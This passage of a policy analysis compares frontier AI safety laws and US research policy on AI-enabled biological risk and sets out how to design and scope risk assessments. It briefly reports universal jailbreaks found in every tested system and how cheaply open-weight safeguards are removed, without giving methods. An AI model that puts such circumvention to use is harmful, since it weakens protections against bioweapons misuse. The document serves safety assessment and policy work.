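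In other ways the definition is narrow. Ten attacks that each injured 20 people wouldn't count, because the harm has to come from a single incident. An outbreak that a well-meaning researcher caused by accident probably wouldn't count either, because the researcher wasn't making a weapon. The law also gives a number for severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material". Two companies could agree that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack and still disagree about whether that is material.

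SB 53 also sets a baseline, by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A company therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot already gives the same answer, as it could under Meta's or Amazon's baseline. This partly prevents the gradual build-up of risk described earlier. But the exclusion covers information, and it is unclear how it would apply to a model that used only public facts to coach a novice through a task they couldn't otherwise finish.

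#### Who checks the developers

New York's amended law has similar requirements, and its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition virtually identical to the other two. The states differ more in how they check compliance.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
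|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

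New York's office can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its requirements could become more specific. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns just over $500 million, and the leading developers earn many times more.

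Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither of the other states has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's bill would have required audits from 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them.

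An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately, but a compliance audit isn't an independent test of the model. If a company's framework considers only novices, the company could pass the audit without assessing what its model can do for an expert.

Outsiders will see only part of the evidence. California lets companies remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This rule suits biological assessments fairly well, since readers can at least see that something is missing. Companies' reports on the risks of internal use are also exempt from public records laws in California and New York.

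### The EU's named risks and its duty to look for others

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

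The Safety and Security chapter of a *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. The chapter combines the two approaches to assessment. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others in a structured way, by listing risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and then deciding which are systemic.

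The Code describes biological risk more broadly than California does. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage they could do. A company that tested only whether its model helps novices would therefore leave out part of the risk the Code names.

For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It gathers published evidence, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in words or in numbers. It then compares the result with criteria it set in advance. For the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based at least partly on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable.

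The duty to look further helps companies find new fields of risk more than it helps them find new risks within biology. A company could search conscientiously, add a risk to public mental health to its list, and still overlook a biological pathway because biological risk was already on the list. Within biology, breadth depends mainly on how many scenarios the company writes and on the Code's requirement for some open-ended testing, which is meant to reveal unexpected abilities. The Code therefore doesn't require a fully exhaustive assessment. A developer that filled in the hypothetical grid of 240 combinations of actors, stages and capabilities would be doing much more than the Code requires.

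The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as well. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people have both the expertise and the security arrangements for the work.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros, which is a much stronger financial reason to comply than California's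 $1 million. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The Act's rules on systemic risk cover only general-purpose models, so they leave out most specialised biological AI tools. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

### US oversight of biological research

Pannu and colleagues built their catalogue of AI capabilities from the categories in US rules on laboratory research, which don't regulate chatbots. They used a policy the White House issued in 2024. In May 2025, an executive order suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and called for a new policy. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, began to carry out the order that spring through notices listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).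 *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, has now replaced the 2024 policy.

The new policy describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules were built around a limited list of regulated pathogens. The new policy still has a list, but of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or bringing back an extinct one. Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these were already in the Fink report of 2004. The seven outcomes also closely match the categories that Pannu and colleagues used, so a catalogue built on those categories can probably keep its headings.

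The policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". That second condition is a severity threshold without a number. The policy gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but sets no minimum size for the surge. Information hazards and losses to agricultural trade can also count. Reviewers who agree about what an experiment would do could therefore still disagree about whether the policy forbids it.

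The screening is much more exhaustive than the list of outcomes. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its biology research, including projects with other funders. Researchers seeking federal funding must state in writing whether their project meets the definitions. For a borderline project, a committee of at least five specialists at the institution weighs the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, a single federal review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

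The review body may also audit up to 25 per cent of researchers' statements that their projects raise no concern. A random audit at that maximum would select, on average, two or three of every ten incorrect statements. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy mostly exempts purely computational work. Researchers may use software to design a new biological agent unless a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. The other restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in biology through a new group instead of banning funding for it.

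A university could therefore use federal money to build a tool that designs dangerous properties, and put it online, without breaking the policy's prohibition. The exemption makes sense if the danger begins only when someone physically makes what the tool designed, but anyone can download a published tool. That includes people whose laboratories receive no federal money, which the policy only encourages to adopt similar checks. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so institutions may still have to screen such projects, even if the projects can then go ahead.

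Some experts think the policy is already too restrictive. In *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026), they say that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. How serious this is will depend on how agencies interpret the severity condition. The policy requires agencies to issue guidance within 120 days (by November 17, 2026) in one passage and within 180 days (by January 16, 2027) in another. Until an agency has issued its guidance and the review system is in place, the 2025 suspension of funding for potentially dangerous research continues.

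### The biological compute threshold

The US once had a rule that applied directly to biological AI models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the government to collect reports from developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The order had also commissioned the National Academies' study of AI in the life sciences, which was published in 2025.

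The lower figure gave the government an easy way to learn which models to look at before anyone had agreed on a test, but exceeding it didn't mean that a model was dangerous. It could also miss influential tools that needed little computing power, such as AlphaFold 2. Because the biological limit covered only models trained mainly on sequence data, it would have exempted a model trained on 45 per cent sequence data and 55 per cent text, using 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That model would have used a hundred times as many operations as the biological limit, but still fewer than the general one.

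The state laws don't replace this rule. A biological tool trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have exceeded the old limit tenfold, but it reaches only a hundredth of California's threshold. Even a much larger tool would fall outside California's law if it were trained only on biological data for a narrow purpose, because the law covers models with broad training data and general uses. California's legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

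### Government testers

Governments can also test models themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates advanced AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the institute's first trends report, from December 2025. In that report, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone.

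This gain is in written work, like the large gains that Zhang and colleagues measured. AISI also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. Without a success rate for similar novices who had no model, we can't tell how much the model helped.

AISI found a *universal jailbreak* (one that works across many kinds of request) in every system it tested, although such jailbreaks were getting harder to find. This matters for any assessment that relies on safeguards to keep a model below a threshold, including the deployment decisions that companies must describe under California's law.

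The US equivalent of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government gave it that name in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, including biosecurity, and to work with companies through voluntary agreements. These agreements let testing start without legislation, but a developer can refuse to take part.

In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in credits for using their models. The lab will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Model testing stays with AISI, which receives another £120 million in the same package, as Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid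 rising threat concerns* reports. If the lab succeeds, it will reduce the harm from an attack but not what any model can do, which would lower a numerical estimate of risk without changing a capability threshold.

The UK and US are also tightening control over synthetic DNA. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that UK ministers were planning to regulate the use of AI in gene synthesis and considering new biological weapons legislation. Homeland Security News Wire links to a report in *Science* that biosecurity experts greeted new US federal rules for ordering synthetic DNA with "tempered praise". Such rules affect whether an attacker can get materials, which no test of a language model measures. Assessors should re-estimate the chance of success at that step after the rules change.

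## Choosing a starting point or combining the two

The law leaves most organisations free to decide where an assessment should start. Five questions help them choose:

1. Are they assessing one system or a whole class of systems?
2. Who has to act on the result, and what can that person do?
3. How much expert time do they have?
4. How quickly are the capabilities changing?
5. Which error would cost more, missing a danger or restricting harmless work?

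Developers of a single-purpose tool can start with a list. A team assessing a general model against a deadline does better to work back from a few outcomes. Someone responsible for a whole class of tools needs a list, because otherwise they don't know which tools there are to test.

The person who acts on the result may need either a decision or a ranking. A release manager has to decide by a certain date whether to release a model, and a threshold gives a yes-or-no answer. An official dividing a budget among 20 projects needs them ranked. Assessors should identify this person before they start, because it is easy to produce results that nobody uses. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, found that researchers had done significant work to evaluate whether AI could help create biological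 threats, but that practical steps to reduce the risk were underdeveloped.

As a rule of thumb, a team shouldn't start with a list that would take more than a third of its experts' time, because too little would be left for testing. The six specialists from the earlier sections have 120 person-days, so they would have to finish their list in 40.

AI capabilities change quickly, so a detailed list may be out of date before the team completes it, and slow trials have the same problem. At a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025, one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The unacceptable outcomes do not change as models improve, though the routes to them may.

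How serious an error is depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can later loosen a filter that blocks too many biologists or tighten one that lets too much through. It can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. She says removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Before an open release, a developer should therefore test for the worst outcomes and also search broadly for others.

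### Four organisations

The table applies the questions to four organisations, with invented amounts of expert time.

| Organisation | What it assesses | What it can do | Expert time | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | One general model | Release, restrict or delay it | 120 person-days | A few unacceptable outcomes |
| Academic group | One biological AI tool | Publish it, withhold part of it or vet users | 3 person-days | A short list of the tool's abilities |
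| Government institute | Many models and tools | Warn developers, advise ministers and test further | 2,000 person-days a year | A broad list |
| Research funder | 800 proposals | Fund, refuse or attach conditions | 40 person-days | The same few outcomes for every proposal |

A developer can test its own model with the safeguards off, which few outsiders can do. But it knows much less about the biological tools that people might connect to the model. The Frontier Model Forum thinks some developers are well placed to test how their agents interact with such tools, but not to monitor the wider range of tools. A developer could use a government's or think tank's list of biological tools to decide which ones to include in its tests.

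An academic group knows what its tool does but may not recognise which abilities are dangerous. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary assessments of new biological models won't be enough, because academics face pressure to publish quickly, developers lack biosecurity expertise, and no standard methods exist. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) suggested a quick way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, based on whether their developers claim capabilities of concern, whether they were trained on highly sensitive biological data, and whether their training used very large amounts of computing power.

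A group could check all three in minutes. However, a small model trained on ordinary data would pass if its developers hadn't noticed a dangerous capability. It would be sensible to add half a day with a biosecurity specialist, which has to happen before publication. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that left data on certain viruses out of a model's training as a precaution. Other scientists added such data to the open model within a few weeks, so the precaution did little to reduce the risk.

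A government institute should start with a broad list because no company is responsible for the tools and data that universities publish. Guerra told Axios that open-source biological tools and data are more concerning than those of drug companies, which already restrict access. The Federation of American Scientists suggests developing a way to rapidly measure uplift on biological tasks and track it over time. An institute that ran the same dozen tests on every major new model could notice a sudden rise in ability and investigate it.

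The funder has 24 minutes for each proposal. If it spends ten minutes checking each one for a few severe outcomes, it will use about 17 of its 40 days. It can then spend half a day on each of the 46 most worrying proposals. Like the new US research policy, this screening combines the exhaustive and threshold-based approaches, because it covers every proposal but looks only for a few severe outcomes. A funder can also impose conditions that don't require it to judge each project. The US medical research agency NIH did this when it linked funding to requirements for buying synthetic DNA and RNA.

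### How one uncertain number changes the choice

In this invented example, a developer knows of 41 pathways. One has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would kill a million people. The other 40 each have a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and would kill 50 people. Multiplying chance by harm gives 1,000 expected deaths a year from the severe pathway and 20 from the other 40 combined. A team that tests only the severe pathway covers 2 per cent of the list but 98 per cent of the expected deaths.

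If the severe pathway is less likely, that share falls:

| Yearly chance of the severe pathway | Expected deaths from it | Expected deaths from the other 40 | Share from the severe pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

In the bottom row, the same narrow assessment misses two-thirds of the expected deaths. The chance in the top row is 100 times that in the bottom row, and nobody knows the real figure precisely enough to choose between the two. Even in Righetti's detailed estimate of the baseline chance of an epidemic, the upper end was 70 times the lower end.

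A team that tests only the severe pathway also risks looking foolish even if its choice was right. Over ten years, at least one of the lesser attacks has a 98 per cent chance of happening, while the severe one has about a 1 per cent chance even in the top row. If a lesser attack happened, the team would have to explain why it had not tested for it.

The figures for the lesser pathways are uncertain too, and probably too high. Together they imply at least one attack in about a third of years, yet Transformer reports that the deadliest use of a bioweapon in modern US history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If each lesser pathway had an annual chance of 1 in 1,000, the 40 together would account for only two expected deaths a year. The severe pathway would then account for 83 per cent of the total, even if its own chance were 1 in 100,000.

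A team can't decide how to spend its time from expected deaths alone, because some pathways take longer to assess. Suppose a proper test of the severe pathway takes 60 person-days, a review of each lesser one takes three, and the resulting safeguards would halve the risk in every case. If the severe pathway has a probability of 1 in 1,000, each day of work on it prevents 100 times as many expected deaths as a day on a lesser one. At 1 in 100,000, a day of work on either prevents the same number, about 0.08 expected deaths per year.

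Given these time requirements, the team loses nothing at any value in the table by testing the severe pathway first, and it still has 60 days to review 20 of the others. This conclusion would change if the severe pathway were much harder to test or if no safeguard could reduce its risk by much.

### The dispute over narrow testing

Pannu and colleagues want assessors to focus narrowly, so that they prevent large-scale harm without obstructing most of biology. *AI and biosecurity* likewise argues that only a narrow set of advanced biological models currently warrants oversight.

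Pannu and colleagues focus on large-scale harms but consider a broad range of ways they might happen. In an earlier version of their paper, they criticise testers for asking whether a model increases the risk of "bioweapons planning". They find the question ambiguous, too narrow and hard to apply to anything except a language model. They would instead ask whether an AI system of any kind makes large-scale harm, intended or not, meaningfully more likely.

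*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., December 2024) argued that researchers were narrowing their assessments in the wrong place. It examined four studies in which people tried to plan attacks with the help of language models. One did not compare using a model with using the internet. RAND's study had 45 participants and OpenAI's had 100, and neither found a statistically significant improvement. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving the number of participants or making clear whether the result was significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies.

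Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at later stages of an attack. They called for analysis of the whole chain, from the first idea to the release of an agent. They also wanted more attention to models built for biology, and more precise accounts of how a model could lead to physical harm.

Because nobody can test a whole pathway at once, researchers rely on what Guerra calls snapshots, and they tend to take them where testing is easy. If most snapshots are of written plans, assessors will learn little about materials or laboratory work. A preference for measurable evidence can make this worse.

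Broad analysis has to come first, even when the testing that follows is narrow. Supporters of narrow testing can correctly reply that assessors don't need to test the whole chain if they test its bottlenecks, but someone has to look at the whole chain to find them.

Peppin and colleagues were right about the missing links, but they read too much into the early results. They wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk, although their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. A study can also fail to find a significant effect because it has too few participants. Peppin and colleagues did warn readers not to treat their paper as a dismissal of the risk.

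They also quoted Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. RAND (2026) argues for acting earlier, because some safeguards take years to build and waiting until the risks are undeniable would leave a dangerous gap. The right standard of proof depends on the decision. A government should want strong evidence before it bans a field of research, but a developer can reasonably act on much less when the safeguard is cheap and reversible.

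Since 2024, researchers have followed some of this advice. The National Academies studied specialised biological tools in 2025, and the Global Risk Index ranked them. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models tested physical work as well as written answers. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) stated that controlled trials had shown significantly stronger results among people with modest scientific backgrounds. That fairly describes the large gains on written and computer-based tasks, but the laboratory trial found a smaller effect that might have been zero. The claim that language models provide no significant uplift is therefore out of date for planning and unsettled for laboratory work.

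The advice to focus on specialised models instead of general ones is the most outdated, because agents can now operate some of the specialised tools. This strengthens the case for analysing the whole chain.

Peppin and colleagues also expected biological tools to improve irregularly, because the data are expensive and often proprietary. In a striking advance in 2026, according to RAND's October podcast that year, AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Even so, Guerra told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The Federation of American Scientists sensibly advises against assuming either that impressive outputs will work in the real world or that today's bottlenecks will last.

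### A combined design

A combined assessment starts with a broad, cheap scan, removes the less severe entries, tests the rest in depth, and repeats parts of the scan when something changes. This is how the invented team of six could divide its 120 person-days:

| Stage | Work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | One hour on each of 140 capabilities and pathways | 17.5 |
| Severity filter | Two people sort the entries separately, then discuss their disagreements | 5 |
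| Check on the filter | One day on each of ten rejected entries, chosen at random | 10 |
| Deep testing | Three capabilities that underlie the 12 remaining entries | 75 |
| Reserve | Reopening the scan after a change | 12.5 |

An hour is enough to record who might benefit from a capability, at which stage, and what obstacles that person would still face, but not to estimate a probability. The team can quickly check the scan against RAND's three groups of risk: AI that lowers the barriers to acquiring a weapon, AI that helps someone get past controls on materials, and AI that makes new designs possible. If the scan has no entries in one of these groups, the team has probably overlooked something.

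The filter should use severity because nobody knows the probability of a severe attack well. A capability such as troubleshooting has no severity of its own, so the team should give it the severity of the worst pathway it could help with. The team should also rate each tool as if a capable agent were operating it. A developer covered by California's law shouldn't set the cut-off above the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

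Checking ten of the 128 rejected entries isn't enough to show that the filter is good. Even if all ten rejections are right, about 30 of the 128 could still be wrong, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If even one of the ten is wrong, that is enough to show that the filter is bad, and the team should loosen it and sort the entries again.

RAND combined the approaches in a similar way, by mapping the full range of actions that could lead to an attack above its cut-off of ten times the scale of COVID-19. The high cut-off kept the project manageable without limiting the search to laboratory work or to one kind of AI. But it also makes RAND's map incomplete for a team that cares about attacks with hundreds of victims.

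The Frontier Model Forum recommends reassessing risks continuously as agents and tools develop, but a small team needs specific events that tell it when to start. It might reopen the scan when:

- a new model scores at least ten points higher than the last one on a troubleshooting test
- an agent completes the standard tasks for a biological tool that agents couldn't previously operate
- the developer decides to publish a model's weights
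- a new laboratory trial contradicts an assumption about a bottleneck
- a government changes its controls on synthetic DNA
- six months pass without any of these events

The team doesn't have to reassess all 140 entries each time. If an agent learns to operate a new tool, the team should reassess the entries that involve the tool, including the ones it rejected. If the developer decides to publish the weights, the team should reassess every entry that relied on filters or user vetting.

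### From a finding to a safeguard

Choosing a safeguard requires knowing who would get help from the model and at which stage, not just that the model helps with biology. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the RAND team studied what different actors could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, then looked at how various measures would slow them down.

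RAND recommends nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems. One expands the screening of customers and products for materials that could go into a weapon. Two detect misuse by monitoring model use in real time and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. The other three aim to deter attackers through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks.

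The table applies this strategy to four invented findings.

| Finding | Safeguards to consider first |
|---|---|
| A model could explain a difficult step to a lone novice | Model safeguards and managed access |
| A model could help a lone novice look for materials | Screening of customers and products |
| An organised group's activity would look harmless to each company separately | Monitoring and shared warning signs |
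| A model could speed up design work in a state programme | Early warning, attribution and rapid response |

The same model could produce all four findings, but making it refuse more questions would mainly address the first. Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow a sophisticated state weapons programme. Such a programme may be able to get around any restriction on access, so RAND would try to persuade its leaders that an attack would do them too much harm or achieve too little. This approach assumes that they fear being identified and punished, so it would do less to stop an attacker who expected to die or wanted to take credit.

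Open models complicate the first row. RAND includes safeguards for them among its nine measures, but Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever make such safeguards tamper-resistant. Until someone does, a developer with this finding must choose between withholding the weights and relying on safeguards later in the pathway, such as screening, which other organisations control.

Companies that share warning signs can notice something that none of them would notice alone. Suppose three different signs each appear in 1 per cent of a million innocent customers. A company that investigated everyone with one particular sign would investigate 10,000 innocent people. If the signs are independent, only about one innocent customer would show all three. But a legitimate vaccine laboratory might well show all three, so there would be more false alarms than this calculation suggests. The Federation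 of American Scientists gives the example of BioWatch, a US programme for detecting biological attacks in cities, which lost people's trust after naturally occurring microbes set off false alarms.

RAND's measures also depend on people outside the organisation that made the finding. Several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone, and no single company can build the system for sharing warnings. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a May 2026 workshop where 15 experts tried to make such measures more practical by identifying the people and resources each would need and how to judge its success. An assessor could do the same on a smaller scale by giving each finding an owner, a deadline and a way to tell whether the safeguard worked.

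RAND's strategy concerns attacks, so it is only a partial guide for responding to a finding about accidents. An earlier report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, matched policy options to the steps of two scenarios, a deliberate attack and an accident during legitimate research. If a model gives careless advice to honest biologists, the developer should consider better warnings and laboratory supervision before it considers vetting users for malicious intent.

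### Signs that an assessment has failed

A reviewer can check for most of these signs without seeing any sensitive details:

- The assessors measured how well people did with the model but not how well similar people did without it.
- The report describes a result as "no significant uplift" without giving the number of participants or the range of effects that the data allow.
- Every test concerns knowledge or written plans, yet the conclusion is about the chance of an attack.
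- The assessors tested the language model and the biological tools separately, although users can connect them.
- The tests used an older model, or a version with safeguards that users of the released version could remove.
- Most of the evidence comes from one contractor or one set of questions, so a single mistake could affect all of it.
- The assessors rejected pathways without recording why, or the only pathways they kept were those with an existing test.
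- The ranking or decision would change if one uncertain probability were ten times higher or lower, and the report doesn't mention this.
- Every finding leads to the same safeguard, whoever the attacker is and whatever stage the model helps with.
- Nobody can name a result that would have changed the decision, or the person who would have had to act on it.
- The assessment has no expiry date, and a new model, tool or laboratory trial has appeared since without anyone reopening it.
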